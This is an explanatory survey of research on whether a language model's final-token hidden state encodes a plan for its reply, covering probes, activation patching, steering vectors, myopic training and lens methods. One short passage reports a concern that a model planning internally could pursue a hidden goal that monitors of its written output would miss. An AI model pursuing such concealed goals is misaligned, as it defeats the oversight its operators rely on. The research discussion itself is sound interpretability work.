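# Does a language model's final-token hidden state encode a plan for its continuation?

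## The final-token state and three ways to read it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write essays this way, one word or part of a word at a time. To get these probabilities, the network computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. It produces the first word of its reply directly from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Many researchers think this state also contains a summary of what the model will go on to write, or even a plan for it, and some build tools for predicting and controlling models on that assumption. The evidence is hard to judge because researchers have used "plan" to mean several different things, and an experiment that establishes one of them may not establish the others.

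### From the prompt to the next token

A language model takes its input as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the introduction to their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, note that English tokens mostly match words, while a German title of 12 words comes to 27 tokens. In their running example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 as the next token. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again, so a 500-token reply takes 500 such steps.

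Most large language models are transformers, which stack roughly a dozen to a hundred similar layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the same book's chapter on transformers, describe the computation as one stream of numbers per token. This residual stream starts as a vector (a list of numbers) representing the token at that position, and every layer adds to it. Within each layer, the feed-forward network works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Attention adds to the stream at one position a weighted sum of information from others, with larger weights for those that score as more relevant. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", attention at "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road", the two things "it" might refer to. Attention in these models only runs backwards, so the stream at position 5 can take in information from positions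 1 to 5 but not from later positions.

A hidden state is the value of the residual stream after a given layer, so a prompt has as many final-token states as the model has layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, so it produces 32 final-token states for one prompt, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. The choice of layer matters because, according to Jurafsky and Martin, the stream represents the current token in the lower layers and usually represents the next token in the highest layers, since the model is trained to predict the next token.

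After the top layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position, $h$, by a matrix $U$ that has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: $y = \mathrm{softmax}(hU)$. Vectors at earlier positions affect these probabilities only through what attention has already carried from them into the last position. Only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, which is why *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* treats it as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on all of the input.

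In a chat, the last prompt token comes after the user's message. Chat models continue a sequence of tokens like any other language model, as Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* explains, so software marks who is speaking with fixed formatting tokens, called chat-template tokens. Suppose a user types "How are you today?", which is five tokens, counting the question mark. In a simple template, the model receives a marker that opens the user's turn, the five tokens, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. This last marker is the eighth token, and the first word of the reply comes from the vector there, not from the vector at "today" or the question mark. Real templates often use several tokens at the end. *COSMIC* (2025), a paper on the internal signals behind refusals, calls the template tokens that follow the user's words post-instruction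 tokens.

The marker is the same in every conversation, so anything its state holds about a particular request came through attention. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) assumes that the whole instruction is available at the marker, as it is at the instruction's last token.

After the model produces the first token of the reply, it predicts the second from a new final position, which can attend to every token of the prompt, including the last. The hidden state at the last prompt token can still affect later text, both through the token it produced and through attention from later positions. The top-layer state has only the first route, because no higher layer can attend to it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) therefore treats the top-layer state as the model's decision about one token and looks for plans in lower layers. The architecture doesn't require later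 positions to use the last prompt token's state at all, since they can draw directly on the rest of the prompt.

### Three readings

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) state the hypothesis most strongly in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They argue that the states from which a model produces its first response token already encode attributes of the entire response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal will appear in a story, which answer will follow an explanation, and whether that answer will be correct. This argument contains three closely related claims of very different strength.

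The weakest is the next-token reading, which holds that the state contains what the model needs to produce the next token. This is undisputed, since the top-layer state determines the next token's probabilities by construction. Even on this reading, the state can carry information about later tokens. If the first word of a reply is "Sorry", a refusal is probably coming, so a state that encoded only that first word would still help predict the rest.

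On the predictive reading, a researcher can recover properties of later text from the state. This is an empirical claim, and several groups have reported positive results. *ParaScopes* (2025), for example, decodes the broad subject of a coming paragraph from the residual stream. Inferring from such results that the model has a plan is more problematic. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to obey length instructions, proposes to probe the state at the first generated token for the length of the finished response, and takes a high correlation to suggest that the model "has formulated a global strategy". Dong and colleagues make the same inference, concluding that the model plans its response if a probe does non-trivially well.

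On the planning reading, the state causes the later text and also shapes the words leading up to that text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a counterexample to show that the predictive reading can hold without planning. A probe on the hidden states of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on could probably predict many future tokens, yet the model only has to add two at each step, which requires no planning. Its state after "4" need not contain anything about 10, because the rule is simple enough for the probe to learn and use to predict 10. A model that always outputs the same token is an even simpler example.

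Dong and colleagues guard against the crudest version of this problem by studying only attributes that the first response token does not determine. But the prompt itself can still make some of these attributes likely. If the hidden state encodes that the prompt is a hard mathematics problem, a probe could use it to predict a long answer, even if the model had not determined the answer's length in advance.

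### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen replace the test of predictability with two causal conditions, and count a model as planning only if it meets both. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to output that word or concept later than the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

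Their main example is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural completion is "an accountant", and to write "an" rather than "a", the model must already represent *accountant* in some form. In Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, they found internal features for *accountant* that raise the probability of "an". In "The capital of Texas", the model may well represent *Austin* by the time it reaches "Texas". If deleting that representation stops "Austin" from appearing later, the model plans forward. It plans backward only if the representation also causes it to write "is", which is unlikely because predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital.

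The accountant case also shows that the readings can overlap. Information about *accountant* helps predict both the next token and the one after it, so finding it in the final-token state does not settle whether models store information purely for later use (pre-caching) or only carry forward what they needed anyway (breadcrumbs).

Other definitions are similar but have different requirements. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as creating a representation that encodes properties of a later goal word, and backward planning as using that representation to generate the words before the goal. Under these definitions, planning is *successful* only if the representation causes the goal word and the intermediate words make it more likely, but neither condition is needed for planning itself. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*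 (2025) requires an internal unit that encodes a future token and also influences the tokens before it. This is looser than Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, because altering a unit might change an earlier word even if the original word did nothing to prepare for the future one. It is safer to include the causal effect in the definition of forward planning, because otherwise a good probe result comes close to counting as planning by definition.

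### Probes, patching and steering vectors

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict some property from a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the state at a chosen layer and position, lets the model write its replies, and labels each reply, for example with its length in tokens. The probe learns to map states to labels, and its score on prompts outside its training set shows whether the property is decodable. Dong and colleagues used probes with a single hidden layer and held out a fifth of the data for this test. Probes give direct evidence about the predictive reading, but they cannot establish the planning reading. This is because probing does not change how the language model runs, and a probe may pick up information that the model never uses.

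In activation patching, the researcher intervenes in the model's computation by saving a state from a run on one prompt and putting it in place of the corresponding state during a run on another. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses this method on rhyming couplets. After the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model might end the next line on "night". If swapping in a state from a run aimed at a different rhyme substantially redirects the output to that rhyme, the patched position and layer count as a causally active planning site. Such a result supports forward planning. To test for backward planning, researchers must also check whether the words before the rhyme change to suit the new ending.

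Hanna and Ameisen used patching to test one of the probing results of Dong and colleagues. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing an animal. On Llama-3 8B, probes on the last prompt token predicted the animal well at nearly every layer, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 among four animals. They then replaced the last-token states of one prompt, at all layers, with those of a prompt that had led to a different animal. The second prompt's animal appeared in under 10% of cases, and the original animal stayed in most. The experiment is strong evidence that this one position does not by itself fix the animal, but weaker evidence that no plan exists anywhere, since later tokens could still attend to the rest of the first prompt. Hanna and Ameisen also note that Llama-3 responded more than the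 other models did.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to hidden states during generation to push the output towards some property. Researchers often compute it by averaging the states on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Maar and colleagues do this with opening lines of verse, for instance lines that rhyme with "sick" and lines that rhyme with "pain". They add the vector at only one token, at or near the end of the first line, and let the model continue without further intervention. They reason that if the state there held no representation of the coming rhyme, changing it would not predictably alter the rhyme several words later. Using a single token matters because a vector added at every step can push each word as it is generated, so its success would show little about what the state at the end of the prompt had stored. Even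 the single-token method shows only that the state can drive later text when altered, not how much it does so without intervention.

### What depends on the answer

The planning reading matters for steering because researchers often compute steering vectors from states at the last prompt token, assuming that these states already encode what kind of reply the model will give. If the states mostly reflect the next token, a vector computed from them may mostly capture how replies begin, and an experimenter could mistake a change in the opening for a change in the kind of reply.

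Forecasting requires only the predictive reading. Dong and colleagues write that people cannot see a model's tendencies until the telling words, or the full response, appear. A probe that works at the end of the prompt would let an operator stop or redirect a reply before the model writes any of it. The model that counts in twos, for example, is easy to forecast. However, a probe that has learned the kind of prompt that usually leads to some behaviour can fail on an unusual prompt, where a forecast would be most valuable.

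Hanna and Ameisen also raise the safety concern that a model able to plan without writing its plan down might pursue a hidden goal that monitors of its written output would miss. They found little complex planning of this sort in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the ability grew with model size, and the largest models now have trillions of parameters.

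## Why training might store future information there, and why it need not

Any plan in a language model's hidden states has to come from training, because nobody programs one in. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model reads existing text and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the total loss. This objective scores only next-token predictions, but it can reward a model for storing information that will matter much later.

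### How later losses reach earlier states

Attention at position 20 reads states that the model computed at earlier positions. If the prediction at position 20 is poor, gradient descent changes the computation there and also the computations that produced those earlier states. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out as a sum. They imagine that the model has a separate copy of its weights at each position, with $\theta_i$ the copy at position $i$. The loss at position $j$, written $\ell_j$, depends on copies 1 to $j$, because attention only runs backwards. In a real model all the copies are the same weights $\theta$, so the gradient of the total loss over $n$ positions is

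$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j .$$

Here $i$ is the position where a computation happens and $j$ is the position whose prediction it affects. A text with three positions gives six terms. The three diagonal terms, where $i = j$, reward a position's computation for improving its own prediction. The three off-diagonal terms, where $i < j$, reward it for improving a later prediction. These off-diagonal terms are the training signal that could lead a model to store something at the end of a prompt for use later in the reply.

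In a text of 64 positions, 2,016 of the 2,080 terms are off-diagonal, but that doesn't necessarily make their part of the gradient larger. Wu and colleagues measured both parts on saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. The diagonal part was consistently larger throughout training.

Storing information for later also takes capacity away from the next prediction, because the same state has to support both. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that training optimises a single set of numbers for both purposes. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *how llms are and are not myopic*, predicts that a model will use most of its capacity for later tokens when the next token is easy. After "The Eiffel Tower", the next token is almost certainly "is", yet the post cites evidence that models retrieve facts such as the tower's location as soon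 as they read its name. The marker at the end of a chat prompt could be a similar case when the reply opens with a stock phrase.

Off-diagonal terms make such storage possible, but they don't show that it happens. Wu and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs, point out that an earlier state can also help later predictions without a trade-off, if the features that best serve the current prediction happen to be the ones later positions need.

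### The prompt stays available

A recurrent network, an older design that carries the past forward in one fixed-size state, has to store everything its reply will need in that state. A transformer has no such bottleneck, since every later position can attend to the whole prompt. If a user asks for a story about a dog, the model can attend to "dog" each time it needs the subject, without having recorded "the story will be about a dog" in the final-token state. More generally, a later position has the same prompt and weights, so the model can often do there whatever computation it would have done at the last prompt token.

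Repeating a computation has limits, however. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) explains that attention passes information from earlier positions only to the same depth or deeper. If an intermediate result appears in a deep layer at one position, shallower layers at later positions cannot read it, so the model must work it out again at a shallower layer or fail. The paper cites an experiment on questions that require one fact to look up another. In some failures, the model found the first fact in a layer too deep for the remaining layers to find the second, and feeding that result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of them.

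Starting early should therefore help most when an answer takes more steps than one pass through the layers allows. It should help least with the subject, tone or format of a reply, which the model can usually get from the request at a later position. Even on arithmetic, models seem to do much of the work at the end of the input. *All for One* (2025) finds that they solve mental arithmetic at the last token, using information transferred from the other tokens. The researchers tested this by replacing states in the early layers with averages that carry no information about the rest of the input. Here the final-token state matters for the answer that comes next rather than for later text.

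### The prompt as a common cause

The prompt determines the final-token state. It also determines the whole reply if the program always picks the most probable token, or the probability of every possible reply if the program samples. The state and the reply will therefore correlate whether or not the model plans, so a state that encodes only "hard mathematics problem" can predict a long answer. To distinguish a plan from this correlation, researchers have to change the state while holding the prompt fixed, or at least show that the state predicts the reply better than the prompt's content does.

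A probe can find exactly the intermediate result that a researcher expects at an earlier position, even if later positions mostly use something else. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), probes on a transformer doing a calculation found quantities resembling a quotient in the states at one of the input digits, most clearly around layer 2. When the researchers blocked the output positions from reading that digit's states in layers 2 to 9, accuracy was 91%. Blocking layer 1 as well brought it down to 35%, about as low as blocking every layer. The output positions relied mainly on information they had read before the quotient-like quantities were strongest.

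### Training without the signal from later tokens

Wu and colleagues tested for pre-caching with myopic training, which removes the off-diagonal terms, and measured how much worse the model became. A position can still use earlier states through attention, but its loss cannot change how the model computes them, because no gradient passes back to earlier positions. Each state is therefore trained only for its own prediction, so any information in it that helps later positions is a breadcrumb.

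They define weights $\tilde\theta$ as myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta,\ldots,\tilde\theta,\theta).$$

Weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if no other weights at the present position would give a lower present-position loss, summed over positions, when all earlier positions use $\tilde\theta$. The myopia gap is the lowest loss myopic weights can reach minus the lowest loss any weights can reach, for the same architecture and data. It is zero if pre-caching brings no benefit. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms converges to myopic weights, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. They estimate the gap by training two models and comparing their losses.

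A small gap means that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching, but a particular model might still do a lot of it. Another measure, the local myopia bonus, tests for this. It compares an ordinary model, which is frozen, with a new model that reads the frozen model's earlier states and is trained only on the present prediction. If the new model does much better, the ordinary model was giving up accuracy on the present prediction to improve later ones.

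Their synthetic task makes pre-caching necessary. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a flag that is on with probability $p$. If the flag is off, the correct output is $x_n$. If it is on, the correct output is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten inputs. The model has only two layers, so its best strategy is to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, even though the output there doesn't depend on it, and add up the ten stored values when a flag is on. Without stored values, a single layer would have to compute all ten sines at once. The table gives the loss divided by $p$, which is 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

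| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models nearly solved the task, and the myopic ones barely improved on always answering zero. The result at $p = 0.01$ is the most striking, because the model learned to compute each sine even though there is about a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need it. Linear probes confirmed this strategy. After the first layer, the state at each position encoded the sine of its own input, and after the second layer it also encoded the sines of the previous ten. A linear probe could not have computed the sine from $x$ itself, since the correlation between $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ is below $10^{-20}$.

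Wu and colleagues found a similar result with multiplication. They trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits. They wrote each number with its last digit first and padded it with zeros to a fixed length. When one factor had four digits and the other eight, the ordinary model got 99% of the products exactly right and the myopic model got 26%. Both models were perfect when either factor had at most two digits, and both failed completely when both factors had eight.

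Like chat-template tokens, the padding zeros are fixed symbols with no content of their own. When Wu and colleagues padded factors of up to five digits to ten places instead of five, the ordinary model improved and the myopic model got worse, falling from 39% to 5% on pairs of five-digit numbers. They attribute this to ordinary training letting the model use the extra positions for intermediate work, which myopic training does not reward. If so, a transformer can learn to do useful work at a token with no content, possibly including the marker that ends a chat prompt.

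On ordinary language the effect was much smaller. The researchers trained GPT-2 small from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training lost only about 6% of the benefit of context. The local myopia bonus was 0.02, so the ordinary model gave up almost nothing at the present position to help with later ones. The myopic model did better at the start of a passage, where there was little stored information to use, and fell behind as the passage went on.

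For larger models, Wu and colleagues further trained eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each on 10 million sequences, using either ordinary or myopic training. From 70 million parameters up, the gap between the two grew with size. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do, and that pre-caching is no longer negligible in larger ones. The forum post reports the same trend from informal experiments on models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but it gives no figures and describes the work as preliminary.

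The Pythia results are harder to interpret than the GPT-2 ones because the Pythia models had already been through ordinary training. Some of the gap may come from losing features that the models already relied on. A more important limitation for plans about whole replies is that every sequence in the language experiments was 64 tokens long, so training could not reward a model for storing information that would help several hundred tokens later. These 2024 results come from models far smaller than current ones, and they leave open how much large models pre-cache over long texts.

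### Tests since 2024

The main follow-up, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), adds a third way for a feature to appear where it does not help the next prediction, called circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at some positions may also run at others where it has no use. A probe could then find a feature at the last prompt token that neither helps predict the next word nor is stored for later use.

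Rofin and colleagues studied a model trained on the board game Othello, which was given only lists of moves and learned to predict legal next moves. Probes could recover the state of squares that were irrelevant to the next move, although less well than that of other squares. The researchers retrained the model and traced how much each part of the gradient contributed to the features for these irrelevant squares. The contribution from the next-token loss was indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval -4.69 to 2.74). Pre-caching contributed a little (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing apparently more (2.93 to 9.91).

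They also repeated myopic training with very small models on short children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. This gap is about six times the one for GPT-2, even though the model was smaller and the text simpler, so the gap cannot depend on model size alone. Wu and colleagues had noted that it depends on both the architecture and the dataset. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model, which suggests that simple syntax needs no pre-caching. Pre-caching did contribute to a feature for how far into the story a passage came.

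Retraining a large model is too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Gemma 2 2B, Google's open model with about two billion parameters. They deleted one internal feature at a time and measured its pre-caching ratio, which compares the effect on all later predictions with the effect on the next one. Features with an unusually high or low ratio were more likely to concern code or other formal structure. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single state, and checked which features it used. At every distance, features with a high pre-caching ratio contributed less than features that mainly served the next prediction. They call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

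This is good evidence that ordinary look-ahead over a few words does not require pre-caching, or storing information purely for later use, at least in a model of this size. Rofin and colleagues also say that look-ahead does not come from implicit planning, which is true only if planning means pre-caching. When a model writes "an" because it represents *accountant*, the representation improves the very next prediction, so a diagonal term reinforces it and myopic training would leave it in place. This still counts as planning under Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, since the representation causes both the later word and the article before it. Myopia experiments therefore test for pre-caching, and a small gap does not rule out backward planning.

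### Learning from text that someone else wrote

The pressure towards backward planning comes from tokens like "an", where the right choice depends on a word further on. It may be weak because of the way pre-training presents text. At each position the model sees the true earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else, a procedure known as teacher-forcing. For a prompt $p$ with a response $r_1, r_2, \ldots$, training maximises

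$$\sum_i \log P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}).$$

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens during training, can prevent it from learning to look ahead because those tokens reveal most of the answer. The test is a maze in the form of a graph, with several separate paths, say five, leading out from a central node. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and the model has to write out the path from centre to goal. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and the easy way to find it is to trace the path backwards from the goal. After that there are no more choices, so the model can copy each next node from the list of links.

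With teacher-forcing, the model always sees the correct first step before it predicts the second, and it quickly learns the copying trick. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once it has learned the trick, the model learns nothing more about the route from the later steps, so it has to learn the whole backward search from the first step alone. If the search takes $l$ operations and each could be any of $|C|$ candidates, there are $|C|^l$ possible procedures. Under their assumptions, a nearly correct procedure scores no better than a wrong one.

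The experiments supported this. The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent design, on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about once in $d$ attempts, where $d$ is the number of paths, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end. Training them to write the path from goal to centre, which requires no look-ahead, greatly improved the results, so the models could represent the solution.

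Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the revealed answer with a repeated blank symbol, so that the model had to predict every step from the graph alone. This worked on some easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not fit even the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) re-examines the task and finds that models can learn it with teacher-forcing in other settings, so training on given text does not inevitably lead to failure.

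The argument probably applies less strongly to ordinary text. In the maze, all the difficulty lies in one token and there is no partial credit, whereas ordinary prose contains many small cases, such as choosing "a" or "an", where looking a word or two ahead improves the prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that story-writing suffers in the same way as the maze, because an author has to choose a backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it, but they say this conjecture is hard to test. Hanna and Ameisen cite the argument as one possible reason that planning appears only in larger models. If a model in training fails to anticipate *accountant* and predicts "a", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't add to the loss on later tokens.

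The forum post calls pre-training consequence-blind because the training text is fixed in advance, so the model's prediction at one position never changes what it has to predict next. Gradients can teach the model to store information that helps it predict later words, but training doesn't reward it for choosing a word that would make its own later text easier to write.

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own responses during training and learns from a score for the result, so a bad early choice can spoil the rest. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained this way may face more pressure to plan, but this remains a hypothesis. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyzes theoretically how reinforcement learning affects planning, but it compares training algorithms by the accuracy and diversity of their outputs,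 which does not show where a model stores a plan. The GPT-2 and Pythia models in the myopia experiments learned only from given text, so their small gaps may understate how much chat models pre-cache, since chat models usually go through reinforcement learning as well.

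## Reading the next few words out of a single state

Myopic training measures how much a model gains by storing information for later tokens, but it doesn't show what any particular state contains. Other researchers have tested this directly by trying to recover the text a model goes on to write from a single hidden state. They have recovered the next few tokens of ordinary text and the broad subject of a coming paragraph. It is harder to tell how much of this was in the state, because most of the recovery tools are themselves language models and can write plausible text from very little information.

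### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest tool is the model's own last step, which multiplies the top-layer state by the matrix $U$ to score every token in the vocabulary. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied this step to states from lower layers of GPT-2, as if the model had stopped there, and called the method the logit lens. After the words "model with 175", some lower layers gave "million" as the most likely next token. By the top layer the prediction had changed to a comma, but the actual text continued with "billion". The lens works because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so lower layers often use roughly the same coordinates as the top one. Where they don't, the output is nonsense. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, got no interpretable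 predictions from the logit lens before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. Their tuned lens uses a trained correction for each layer, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Both lenses show how the next-token prediction forms across the layers, but neither predicts later tokens.

### Future Lens: one to three tokens beyond the next

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to later tokens, using GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The state at "in" has to lead to "New", because that is the next token. They tested whether "York" and "City" could also be recovered from that state.

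The first two methods are linear maps. One maps the state at "in" directly to a score for each of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary, and is trained to predict the token that will follow "New". The other is trained to predict the top-layer state the model will have at "New", and the model's own output step is then applied to the result. Pal and colleagues trained a separate map for each layer and each distance, using 100,000 positions from the Pile, the text collection on which GPT-J was trained.

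The third method transplants the state into an unrelated prompt. The researchers run GPT-J on a prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" and replace the state at its last token with the state from "in" at the same layer. Nothing in this prompt suggests New York, so if the model then writes "New York City", the information came from the transplanted state. A failure is less informative, because the state might contain the information in a form that this prompt does not bring out.

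For this reason the fourth method replaces the generic words with a learned prompt, a sequence of ten vectors. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors to make the model's predictions after the transplant match its predictions in the original text, while the model's weights stay fixed. Pal and colleagues trained one such prompt for each layer, on 10,000 positions, mainly to predict the token after the next one.

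The table shows how often each method's top choice matched GPT-J's own, at the best layer for that method.

| Method | One token beyond the next ("York") | Two beyond ("City") | Three beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear map to the later top-layer state | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Transplant into a generic prompt | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Transplant into a learned prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

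For comparison, a bigram model, built only from counts of adjacent token pairs in 900,000 documents, scored 20.1% at predicting the token after next. The learned prompt more than doubled this, and the generic prompt barely matched it. The learned prompt did best with states from around layer 14, in the middle of the model, whereas accuracy on the next token was highest at the last layer. Information about later tokens is therefore easiest to recover before the last layer, where later positions can still attend to it.

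The transplant methods, however, use more information than the linear maps. They add the tokens of the original continuation to the prompt before each new prediction, so the model predicts "York" from the transplanted state and the word "New", and "City" from the state and "New York". The linear maps have only the state. This probably explains why the linear maps get worse with distance while the generic prompt gets better, since a language model that already has "New York" in its prompt needs little help to continue. The bigram baseline partly controls for this at one token beyond the next. A stricter control would keep the learned prompt and the added tokens, remove the transplanted state, and measure how much of the accuracy remained. Until someone runs that control, the gap of seven to nine points between the linear maps and the bigram model is smaller but cleaner evidence that the state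 itself contains information about later tokens.

The choice of test positions also raises the scores. Pal and colleagues drew all 1,000 from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which they did to simplify the analysis. This selects predictable text, such as names, stock phrases and passages that GPT-J may have memorised from the Pile. Where the first word of a phrase is easy to predict, the second usually is too. Their own breakdown shows how much predictability matters. At one token beyond the next, the accuracy of the learned prompt depended on how confident GPT-J was in its next-token prediction:

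| GPT-J's confidence | Accuracy of the learned prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 95% |

The model tends to be confident at positions where it is right, so 48.4% overstates what the method would achieve on ordinary text. The bigram model probably also scores higher on these selected positions, so the margin between the two is less distorted than the 48.4% score.

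Pal and colleagues checked whether long names account for the effect, since a model that starts "New York City" has little choice about how to finish. Accuracy on names of several tokens was similar or slightly lower, at 44%, 42% and 37% for the three distances. The information is therefore not confined to names, although other fixed phrases could still account for much of it.

In their example "Marty McFly from", the lowest layers at "from" decode to places such as Havana, as if the sentence were about where someone comes from. Towards the top, the decoded text becomes "Back to the Future", the film in which Marty McFly appears. The state thus contains a four-word title before the model has written any of it. But the model needs to identify the film to produce even "Back", so the rest of the title may be a breadcrumb, as "York" may be when the model predicts "New". This agrees with Rofin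 and colleagues, who found that look-ahead over a few tokens relies mostly on features that serve the next prediction.

The transplants add some causal evidence, because moving one vector changes what the model writes several tokens later. They show that the state is enough to produce "New York City" in a prompt with no other source for it. In the original sentence, the model can still attend to "Madison Square Garden" when it writes "York", so the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the state at "in" to write it.

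### Eight tokens ahead in ordinary text

Pal and colleagues predicted at most three tokens beyond the next and used one model from 2021. *Where's the Plan?* includes a test that goes further, on newer models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The researchers took 1,200 passages from the Pile, let each model continue them, and trained linear probes at every layer to predict the token the model would produce a given number of places later. They counted a probe as correct if the right token was among its five best guesses. The baseline was a unigram model, which ignores the context and always guesses the most frequent tokens.

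Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, it was indistinguishable from the unigram baseline at every layer of all three models. With about 21,000 test positions, the margin of error was about half a percentage point, so the test could have detected a small advantage. Although the newer models are much more capable than GPT-J, a linear probe on ordinary text still found no information about the specific token eight positions ahead.

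This is a limit on what linear probes can recover, and a stronger decoder might do better, as the learned prompt did in *Future Lens*. The probes also had to learn separate weights for every token in the vocabulary from only about 100,000 training positions. Still, the result makes it unlikely that models routinely store the wording of the next sentence in an easily readable form. How well the probes do also depends on the text. In the same study, probes at the end of a line of rhyming verse predicted the coming rhyme far better, although it was on average eight tokens away.

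Predicting the exact token is also a demanding test. The state at the start of a paragraph about migraines could encode the subject without determining whether the eighth token is "the" or "your". A probe for the eighth token could therefore miss a good representation of what the model is about to discuss.

### Words that may come at any later point

The Jacobian lens, a successor to the logit lens, drops the requirement that a word appear at a particular distance. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the state at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ would change the top-layer state at that position and at every later position $t'$. They average this effect over positions and over a thousand prompts:

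$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranking of the words that the state tends to make the model write, now or later. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the state unchanged.

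Because $J_\ell$ is an average over many contexts, a high-ranking word is one that the state generally makes more likely, and it may not appear in the current reply. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens produced "halfway" and "done" as the count went on, though neither word was in the prompt or the reply. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next token. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) similarly divides the lens's readouts into predictions of nearby tokens and a small number of important concepts.

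The lens is therefore useful for finding out what a state might contain, but the model won't necessarily write the words in its ranking. How well the lens works may also depend on the model's size. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an informal test on two small models, found that it was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next five tokens.

### Regenerating a paragraph from the break before it

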